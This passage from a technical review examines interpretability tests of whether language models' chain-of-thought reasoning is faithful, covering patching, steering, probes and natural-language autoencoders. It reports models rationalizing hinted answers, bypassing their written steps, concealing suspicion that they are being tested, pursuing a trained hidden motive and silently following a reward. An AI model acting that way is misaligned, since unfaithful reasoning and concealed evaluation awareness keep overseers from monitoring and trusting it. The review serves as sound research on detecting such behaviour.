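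One technical reason is that the names can differ in their number of tokens, and the researchers then had to cut the copied states to fit. Another is that the patch is applied after layer 8, whereas editing the text amounts to patching the word's embedding before the first layer, if the two words have the same number of tokens. With the later patch, information about "Tellik" can still reach other positions through attention in the earlier layers. In some of the 111 cases, the model may therefore have used the written step but drawn on it before the patch took effect.

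For Qwen3-4B, the gap between the two tests was 20.2 points on two-hop questions and 6.6 on six-hop ones. The patching rate stayed between 75% and 79%, so the gap must have narrowed because text editing succeeded less often on longer questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that text editing is most misleading on easy questions, where the model's reasoning looks most fluent.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the patching rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. The researchers interpret this as reasoning that turns into mere narration as questions get harder. However, part of the decline may reflect lack of skill rather than a bypass of the written steps, because switching to the predicted answer also requires the model to complete all the remaining lookups correctly, which is harder for a weak model on a long question. The text-editing scores were 9 to 19 points above the patching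 rates, so they must have fallen from at least 77% at two hops to at most 49% at six. Even with the new word visible in the text, the model failed to reach the predicted answer in more than half of the six-hop cases. The six-hop rate may also rest on few questions, since only 120 were usable in total.

### The CoT Mediation Index

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) measure the same kind of dependence without a predicted answer. They run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without, copy states from the run without reasoning into the other at the positions of the reasoning, and measure how much the log-probability of a reference answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning.

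Let $y$ be the reference answer, $P(y)$ its probability with the reasoning intact, $P_{\text{CoT}}(y)$ its probability after a patch at the reasoning positions, and $P_{\text{ctrl}}(y)$ its probability after a control patch. For each layer,

$$\Delta_{\text{CoT}}=\max\left(0,\ \log P(y)-\log P_{\text{CoT}}(y)\right),\qquad \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}=\max\left(0,\ \log P(y)-\log P_{\text{ctrl}}(y)\right),$$

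where the control drop is an average over several random choices of positions. The CoT Mediation Index is

$$\mathrm{CMI}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}\right)}{\max\left(\Delta_{\text{CoT}}+\Delta_{\text{ctrl}},\ 0.001\right)}.$$

If the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, the researchers set the index to 0 to avoid dividing noise by noise. They call 1 − CMI the bypass score. The index runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the share of an answer that depends on the reasoning, as these invented drops show.

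| Drop from patching the reasoning | Drop from control patches | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.004 / 0.008 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows get the same score although the effects differ a hundredfold. In the third row, patching the reasoning nearly halves the probability of the answer, but the index is 0 because random patches lower it just as much. The random positions can lie in the question, and an answer may well depend on the question as much as on the reasoning. An index of 0 can therefore mean at least two very different things, and readers need the separate drops in probability to tell them apart.

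Sathyanarayanan and colleagues computed the index for eleven models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", that take several unstated steps to answer. These are some of their averages over all layers.

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers with an average CMI above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | All 32 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 20 of 32 |
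| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 11 of 28 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 29 to 31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 29 to 31 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 1 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | None |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times its size. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning makes a model depend more on its written steps, but a comparison of two models that differ in several respects is weak evidence for that.

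In the original table, the rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, including the number of layers and the percentage of active layers. Two models from different families are unlikely to match so exactly, so one row is probably a copying error. This doesn't directly affect the figure for Qwen3-4B, but it is a reason not to rely on any single value in the table until someone has recomputed it.

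A larger problem with the index is that the "reasoning" in the StrategyQA prompts was supplied with the dataset, not written by the models. It consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence, followed by the phrase "Let's think step by step." A model that ignores supplied reasoning may still rely on reasoning it generates itself.

The choice of donor run is also questionable. The prompt without reasoning goes straight from the question to the final answer, so it is much shorter. The researchers copy each state to the same token position in the other run, but the short prompt may have no token at most of the positions that the reasoning occupies. Where it does have one, the token may belong to the final answer, which the researchers include in both prompts. Copying such a state could make the reference answer more likely, and the formula would then give a drop of 0. The researchers do not explain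 how they handled the difference in length.

They also report a near-total bypass on ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but the only "reasoning" in these prompts was the phrase "Let's think step by step." They scored a true and a false answer to each question, and the index was 0 in 17 of the 20 cases and never above 0.0092. Because the prompts contained no reasoning steps, an index near 0 can't show whether models bypass their reasoning.

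The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are more informative because the prompts contained full worked solutions. For DialoGPT-large, an older chat model, the index was 0 on five of 20 problems and reached 0.868 at its highest. The researchers observed that problems with more calculation tended to score higher, plausibly because a model can hold a short calculation in its internal states but may need the written steps for a long one.

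### Two verdicts on Qwen3-4B

The targeted patches indicated that Qwen3-4B depended on about three quarters of its written steps, but the CoT Mediation Index indicated that it didn't depend on its reasoning at all. The studies also ranked the models in opposite orders, with Qwen3-4B ahead of Qwen3-1.7B on the targeted patches and behind it on the index.

| | Targeted patches | CoT Mediation Index |
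|---|---|---|
| Task | Lookups of invented names | 20 yes/no questions from StrategyQA |
| Reasoning | The model's own steps | Text supplied with the dataset |
| Donor run | The same question with one fact changed | A short prompt without reasoning |
| States replaced together | One name in one step | All the reasoning positions |
| Score | How often the answer becomes the predicted one | Drop in the answer's log-probability compared with random patches |
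| Result for Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 0.0000 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that the index may be low because attention has already carried the information from the reasoning to other positions by the layer they patch, so replacing the states at the reasoning comes too late. They therefore treat a low index as a sign of a possible bypass, not proof of one. The targeted patches in Qwen3-4B had no effect from layer 20 onwards, which confirms that this transfer happens there.

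This can't be the whole explanation, because the index was 0 in every layer, including the early ones, where the targeted patches worked best. If the model had used the supplied text, a patch in the first layers should have been early enough to have an effect.

The formula alone doesn't explain the difference either. Replacing the drops with the targeted study's switch rates gives (76.9 − 11.3) / (76.9 + 11.3) = 0.74. This is only an illustration, because the formula is meant for log-probabilities, but it shows that subtracting a control doesn't necessarily reduce a strong effect to 0.

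The remaining possible explanations for the difference are the task and the donor run. A model that has learned when Aristotle lived can answer the laptop question without written reasoning steps, but it has to look up the sor of Tellik. In the lookup task, writing each name also saves the model from doing two lookups in one pass. The task could plausibly have a strong influence, because the same model followed between 22% and 78% of Somov and colleagues' edits, depending on the task. The mismatch in length between the two prompts may have added to the difference by making the patches ineffective.

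The targeted study is better evidence because it used reasoning that the model had written itself, its patches had a predicted result, and its controls behaved as expected. But its result applies to lookups and doesn't automatically extend to questions that the model could answer from memory or from an expert's hint. For those questions, the index suggests that the model may bypass its written reasoning but doesn't establish that it does. Running both tests on the same questions, with the model's own reasoning, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

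### Moving reasoning into a run without it

Other researchers work in the opposite direction, taking states from a run with reasoning and inserting them into a run where the model must answer immediately. If the answer improves, the states contained useful information, although the model may not have used it in the original run.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K. They first had the model reason step by step and recorded the residual stream at each token. Then they gave it the same problem with an instruction to write only the final number. At the last position of this prompt, they inserted one recorded state after the layer it came from and let the model continue.

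| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering at once | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The patches worked even with states from chains of thought that led to a wrong answer. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. In its reasoning, Llama calculated 145% of 200 as 0.145 × 200 = 29, and it answered 229. When the researchers inserted the state at the word "find" from this failed reasoning, the model calculated 290 pears and gave the correct total of 490. For all but six of the roughly 200 problems that Llama's reasoning had got wrong, at least one patch succeeded.

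Requiring at least one patch to give the correct answer is a lenient standard, because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning in about half of the layers. With 200 tokens and a 32-layer model, that makes about 3,200 attempts per problem. When the states came from failed reasoning, an average of 12.6% of the patches on a problem gave the correct answer, and the median was 8.1%.

Many of the patches seem to have made the model start reasoning again, despite the instruction not to, and do better than in its first attempt. The paper's title suggests instead that the states themselves contain the solution. For Llama, 62.5% of the patches that made the model write full reasoning gave the correct answer, compared with 10.8% of those that produced only a bare answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, although little of the calculation had taken place by then.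 Patching in states at verbs succeeded in 41.8% of cases, compared with 13.2% for states at the numbers going into a calculation.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took patches that had succeeded and replaced the inserted states with random vectors of the same length. The model still reached the correct answer in 20.7% of these cases, so the content of the states matters. But the control doesn't show whether the effect comes from information about the problem or from a general signal to reason in steps. Testing that requires inserting states from the reasoning on a different problem.

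In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran this control on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 32 simple word problems. One prompt included a worked example with reasoning, and the other included an example with only an answer. They took each attention head's output at each token of the model's reasoning and inserted it into the answer-only run, just after the words "The answer is". No single head had a meaningful effect. They then grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together.

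They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those in the run with reasoning. This divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most 0.693. They also calculated a normalised score for how much of the correct answer's logit lead over the best alternative was recovered.

| States inserted into the direct run | Divergence from the run with reasoning | Recovered lead of the correct answer |
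|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0% |
| From reasoning on the same problem | 0.2415 | 17.8% |
| From reasoning on another problem | 0.2594 | 9.6% |
| Random | 0.4018 | −0.3% |

Patching in states from another problem reduced the divergence by 0.127, compared with 0.145 for states from the same problem. By this measure, about 88% of the effect was not specific to the problem. When the effect was measured by the correct answer's lead, the share was about 54%. Much of what the patches carried over must be general information, such as what kind of token comes after reasoning. Without this control, an experimenter could easily mistake this general information for the content of the reasoning.

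Dura and colleagues also set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero while the model reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%, compared with 37.5% when they zeroed the same number of random heads. Zeroing the chosen heads also cut accuracy on bare equations from 34.4% to 9.4%, while zeroing random heads left it unchanged, so the chosen heads contribute to arithmetic in general. Without them, the model sometimes failed to write "The answer is" or mixed up the problem with the worked example. The drop to 0% shows that the model needs these heads, but not that its answers depend on the content of the written steps.

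Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) patched smaller units than heads in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. For GSM8K problems, they copied features from a prompt with three worked examples into a prompt with only the question, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

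In Pythia-2.8B, copying just two features raised the log-probability of the answer by more than 3.2 in one setting, which would make the answer about 25 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. In Pythia-70M, which is 40 times smaller, copying features did not reliably help and often hurt. Chen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

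The researchers patched only layer 2 at the last token of the input, before the model had written any reasoning steps. The experiment therefore measures the influence of the worked examples in the prompt, and can't support a conclusion about the faithfulness of the steps the model writes afterward.

It is also unclear what the copied features represent. Copying features chosen at random often raised the probability of the correct answer more than copying those that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Alternatively, the features may not have matched. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in the other. If they encoded each run with its own autoencoder, copying feature 17 from one run to the other would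 have replaced it with an unrelated feature.

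## Testing whether the answer was settled before the reasoning was written

Before the model writes any reasoning about the gallium and indium question, its internal states can depend only on the prompt. Suppose a probe can predict from the state at the last token of the prompt that the model will answer B. The model then writes that indium melts at 20 °C, which is false, and answers B. It looks as if the model already had its answer and made up a melting point to support it.

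The probe alone can't show that the answer was settled before the reasoning was written. It might be detecting the letter in the expert's line, which the model may not use, or a first guess that the model later ignores. The experimenter also has to change the early state while leaving the question unchanged. If the answer changes and the model gives reasons for the new answer, the early state helped produce both, and rationalization becomes a likely explanation.

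### Predicting which answers a hint has changed

Mirtaheri and Belkin worked on the first half of this test with Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked each question once without a hint and once for each answer option with a hint towards that option. They then labelled the hinted responses by comparing the answers.

| Answer without the hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
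|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| B | B | B | Aligned |

Some hints were expert recommendations, as in the running example. Others put the option in an XML tag, or in an earlier reply that the model then had to explain. Motivated responses were most common with the earlier reply and least common with the tag.

Once the model has answered, resistant responses are easy to spot because their answers differ from the hint, but motivated responses are hard to tell from aligned ones.

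Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on this task and compared them with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which they gave the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. For the expert and tag hints, they left out responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so neither method could rely on an open admission. They measured success by AUC, which is 50% for random guessing. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen motivated response higher than a randomly chosen response of the other kind.

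| State the probe reads | Motivated responses compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Aligned and resistant ones | AUC of 65% to 82% |
| Before the reasoning | Aligned ones | About as good as GPT-5-nano with the full text |
| After the reasoning | Aligned ones | Well above GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, slightly above for Llama |

They report the comparisons with GPT-5-nano as plots, without listing the scores. The probes had an advantage because they learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions.

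The probes may also have been able to separate motivated from aligned responses without detecting the hint's influence. If the model answers a four-option question correctly without a hint, its response is aligned when the hint points to the correct option, and can be motivated only when the hint points to a wrong one. On such questions, a probe could tell the two kinds apart by detecting only whether the hinted option is wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin mention that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. Testing the probes only on responses with wrong hints would remove this shortcut.

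Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to predict, from the model's activations, which option the hint favoured. When Qwen answered exam questions from MMLU with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy in layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

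The model can still access the hint at the low point of this U-shaped curve, because each probe reads only one position, while the states at the expert's line remain available to attention throughout. The rise near the end could partly reflect the coming answer, which matches the hint in motivated and aligned responses. But the probes also recovered the hinted option at the end of the reasoning when the model had not followed the hint, so the coming answer can't fully explain the rise.

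Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on play any causal role in the answer.

### Steering the answer and reading the reasons

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran both halves of the test on five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a behaviour is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

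Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the residual stream at the colon and averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer with yes and with no. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}.$$

They randomised the order of the options so that $w$ separates yes from no rather than option A from option B. They then predicted the answers to new questions from how closely the state at the colon pointed along $w$. For every model, the AUC was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, but only 0.688 to 0.878 on logic, where writing out the reasoning generally helped accuracy most. The models probably worked out many of the logic answers while writing the reasoning.

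The researchers then steered the models, which means adding a chosen direction to internal states as the model runs. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the state $x$ in one layer with

$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha w,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. This changed answers more often than pushing equally hard in a random direction at right angles to $w$, for every model and task. The random pushes also had an effect, which generally levelled off at about half of the answers, as it would if the model were guessing between yes and no.

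GPT-5-mini judged the reasoning in cases where steering had led to a wrong answer. Some models had invented a premise. One wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and accepted an implausible sentence about him. Others stated true premises and drew the wrong conclusion. One noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, the first round of judging gave these counts:

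| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 | 40 |
| **At least one premise false** | 47 | 108 |

Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a premise that fits the answer takes intact reasoning, so steering can't simply have damaged the model. This is fair for the 47 responses in which a false premise supported the conclusion. But more than half of the sample had both faults, and such responses became more common as the steering got stronger.

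The size of the push may explain some of this damage. In the Messi example, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 8, which moves a state by eight times the gap between the average "yes" and "no" states. Patching in a state from a real run would avoid such extreme values.

Even the well-formed false arguments have two possible explanations. The model may have invented a fact to support its new answer, or steering may have changed what the model represents about Messi, in which case the text is an accurate account of a disturbed computation.

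The broken inferences suggest that the answer bypassed the written reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern without steering or hints, in which a model writes reasoning that is often sound and then answers without using it. But Cox and colleagues steered every token, including those of the answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase. A closer test of an early commitment would change only the state at the colon and let the model compute all later states without intervention.

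### Steering reasoning models

Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Steering hardly changed its answers, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. The probe could predict the answer before the model wrote its reasoning, but the researchers could not show that the model used the information the probe found. Steering may have had little effect because of the direction they used. *ChainSearch* (2026) points out that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering.

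Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks.

At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the decision was steered. Vectors of similar size taken from an unrelated true/false task reversed no decisions, which is good evidence that the effect was specific to the decision about the tool.

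In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was one for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned that the user wanted the song, so it should set the volume to 100.

Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 cases from one benchmark in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in the other five it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. Although this looks like rationalization, tool calls often need values for their settings, and a model steered into an unsuitable call may have to invent them whether or not it is defending a decision.

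Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned before acting. Steering towards a tool call reversed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without it on one benchmark, and 53% and 27% on the other. Steering may have acted partly through the written reasoning, since turning the reasoning off should have made little difference if the early decision bypassed it. However, the researchers steered at every token, so longer responses also received more steering.

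### When the answer stops changing

A model may also settle on its answer partway through its reasoning. To find out when, researchers can cut off the reasoning after each step and make the model answer immediately. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first cut at which the model gives the correct answer. It calls reasoning temporally faithful if the model stops writing at that point, and distinguishes this from causal faithfulness, which requires the written steps to have caused the answer.

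*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used early exits of this kind on three model families and found that the probability of the final answer often became fixed in a single step. In some configurations, up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after that step.

The amount of unnecessary text depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe to stop the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B early. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy stayed similar on both.

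In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the model's states with its text at every step. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They counted the model as committed while the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared in it.

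Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two signs agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers classed 58.0% of the mismatches they counted as "confabulated", meaning that the model kept writing while the internal probability barely changed.

Both signs refer to the correct answer, so they can't reveal an early commitment to a wrong one, as in the example with the expert. The text check is also crude, because it counts a sentence as reaching the answer even if the sentence mentions the correct option only to reject it.

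Li and colleagues ran three tests of whether these signs and steps had any causal role:

- **Replacing text.** Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more damage. This is good evidence that the final answer seldom needed the confabulated steps.
- **Cutting the reasoning.** Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the researchers cut the reasoning at a confabulated step than when they cut it at a random one. If confabulated steps tend to come late, however, cutting there leaves more of the useful reasoning in place.
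- **Removing the answer's direction.** The researchers removed from a state the direction that raises the correct answer's logit. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, the highest figure coming from one model on 20 planning questions. In late layers, the removal lowers that logit directly, so it would affect the output however the model had reached its answer.

None of these tests shows that the steps before the model committed to an answer were unnecessary. Reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on tasks where the two signs agreed least, although one planning benchmark accounts for much of that correlation. A chain of thought can evidently help a model reach an answer without showing when the model settled on it.

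### A first guess or a final decision

An answer that can be read from the model's internal state before the reasoning is written may be a first guess, which the model then checks by reasoning and keeps because the check confirms it. The early state would then predict the final answer very well, even though the model would have changed its answer if the check had failed.

Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the predicted answer. This is some evidence that the models were really checking their answers in those responses, and that the text reflected real uncertainty.

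Removing the reasoning can't show whether the model had only guessed an answer or had already settled on it, because a model should give the same answer without the reasoning if the reasoning would have confirmed its guess. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer is more informative, because a model that had only guessed should change its answer. Cox and colleagues ran both tests, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. The ranges below cover their five models.

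| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed after removing the reasoning | Answers changed after a misleading argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The early answer was almost perfectly readable on both of the first two tasks, but a misleading argument overturned it much more often on anachronisms. A high AUC therefore doesn't show how easily an answer can be overturned. On logic, removing the reasoning changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers even though its AUC was only 0.690, so a low AUC doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

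Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it. This only partly supports the innocent explanation, because GPT-5 wrote the misleading arguments by editing the model's own reasoning. A model that changes its answer when someone else inserts a contrary argument may still never write one against its own first guess.

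To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change the early state and leave the model free to write its own reasoning. Suppose the model correctly answers A when the question omits the expert's line, and the experimenter patches a state favouring B into the last token of that prompt. If the model checks its guess, its reasoning should state that indium melts at about 157 °C and return to A. If it rationalizes, its reasoning should give a false, lower melting point or some other reason for B.

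The experimenter then holds the written reasoning fixed and changes the early state to test whether that state can also affect the answer directly. They run all four combinations of an early state that favours A or B with a text that favours A or B.

| Early state favours | Written reasoning favours | Answer if the reasoning decides | Answer if the early state decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
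| A | B | B | A |
| B | A | A | B |
| B | B | B | B |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the explanations. Cox and colleagues tested misleading text without steering, and they tested steering while letting the model write its text freely. They did not change the early state while keeping the reasoning fixed.

### Turning states into text

A probe finds only what its designer trained it to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method, developed at Anthropic, that translates a model's internal state into ordinary language.

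The method uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single state in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the state. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original state $h$. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

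$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it reproduces every state perfectly.

This score doesn't reward a description for being true or readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the descriptions mostly stayed readable.

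One example resembles the early commitments described above. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before the tool ran and had relied on that value.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how internal features affect an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This is evidence that the features were present and that Claude used them, although a gradient estimate is weaker evidence of use than an exact patch.

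In a simulated scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one description of Claude's activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but Claude's reasoning expressed no such suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports similar signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where Claude never voiced the suspicion. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations.

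The researchers counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens indicated a test, so sampling more tokens could raise these percentages. They don't measure how strongly Claude "believed" it was in a test.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They also warn that because the verbalizer is a language model, it could infer things that the state doesn't contain.

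No one can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect whether it does. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, and the share of transcripts with signs of a test fell or stayed the same in all eleven. On six evaluations, steering Claude towards a representation of being tested raised the share, and steering it away lowered it.

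They also tested the descriptions on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden motive. An AI agent had to discover the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, so the descriptions evidently contained information about the motive.

The researchers tested cause and effect with a prompt that asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but whose instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's internal state at one token of the formula. They converted both versions of the description back into vectors and added the difference to the state at that token. Claude gave odd numbers more often after this change than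 after a change in a random direction.

Unlike the steering by Cox and colleagues, this intervention changed one early state and let the model compute the later ones. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" also doesn't specify an answer, so the intervention probably worked through Claude's representation of the reward. However, Claude's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

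## Tracing an explanation error to a part of the model

Suppose an experimenter has shown that the model relied on its false statement "Indium melts at 20 °C" when it answered B. The model may have recalled the false figure from training, or picked a number below gallium's 30 °C because the expert recommended indium. Putting the correct melting points in the prompt would probably fix the error if it came from memory, but a model that argues for whatever an expert recommends could find another argument for B.

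### A procedure for finding the source

The steps below use the false melting point as an example and assume that each number is a single token.

1. **Pick the decisive token.** This is the first token that commits the explanation to the false claim, here "20". To check the choice, replace it with "157" and let the model continue. If the model still answers B, the number may not have influenced the answer, so trace the answer letter as well.
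2. **Trace it.** Give the model the text up to "Indium melts at" and use the logit difference $z_{20}-z_{157}$ as the score. Prepare several comparison prompts that each change one possible source, such as the expert's recommendation or the name of the metal.
3. **Classify the source.** Find out which restored states bring back the preference for "20", and in which comparison.
4. **Intervene there.** Insert a state that should lead to a particular new number, and write down the prediction beforehand.
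5. **Check the explanation and the answer separately.** Let the model write the rest, and see whether the number and the answer both change as predicted. Repeat the test with a state from an unrelated prompt.

Each suspected source leads to a different prediction:

| Suspected source | State to replace | Donor run | Predicted number | Answer if the model uses the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong memory about indium | Every "indium" | The same text about tin | About 232, tin's melting point | A |
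| The expert's recommendation | "B" in the expert's line | The expert recommends A | Above 30, perhaps 157 | A |
| A figure elsewhere in the prompt | That figure | The same text with "10" there | 10 | B |

A guess has no such source, so if the model guessed, the number should change when the experimenter rewords the prompt without changing the question.

The experimenter can often narrow down the possible sources before patching. If the model still writes "20" when the expert recommends A, the recommendation is probably not the source. Sources can also combine, for example if the model weakly recalls several figures and the recommendation leads it to pick the lowest. Then more than one of the interventions should change the number.

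If the number changes but the answer doesn't, the experimenter has found the source of the false statement but not of the answer. With a post-hoc explanation, the answer can't change because it is already in the text. Finding the source also doesn't guarantee that editing the model's weights there would correct the error.

### Trace patterns for memory, context and guesses

Identifying an answer's source is easier if different sources produce different patterns in a trace. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, tested this with Fakepedia, a collection of generated paragraphs that contradict facts GPT-2 XL can state correctly. One paragraph implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They call the model's answer grounded if it matches the paragraph (Rome) and ungrounded otherwise (for example, Paris).

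Models differ greatly in which source they use. When the researchers had models choose between the paragraph's answer and the true one, GPT-4 Turbo chose the paragraph's answer in 1% of cases and Mistral 7B in 90%. An instruction to rely only on the paragraph raised these figures to 28% and 92%. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an answer came from a text just because the text was in the prompt.

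Monea and colleagues then traced GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Instead of adding noise to the subject, they replaced its tokens with special tokens that stand for no text. They therefore didn't need to average over noise samples, though such input is also unlike ordinary text. They also restored states at all layers of a token position together, separately for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. This grouping made the trace 48 times faster for GPT-2 XL, but a grouped trace can't show which layer mattered.

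In ungrounded responses, restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect. This fits the original causal traces and suggests that the model was recalling a fact. In grounded responses, no single component stood out. The researchers trained a classifier on 18 measurements from the traces of 4,000 GPT-2 XL responses, half of them grounded. It correctly classified 92.8% of the held-out responses.

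In Fakepedia, however, the answer alone shows whether the model followed the paragraph, because the paragraph always contradicts the model's memory. A trace would be more useful when the two agree, such as when the paragraph places the tower in Paris. The researchers tested the classifier only on conflicts, and they warn that it may not be as accurate in other settings. Some of the ungrounded answers may also have been guesses rather than memories.

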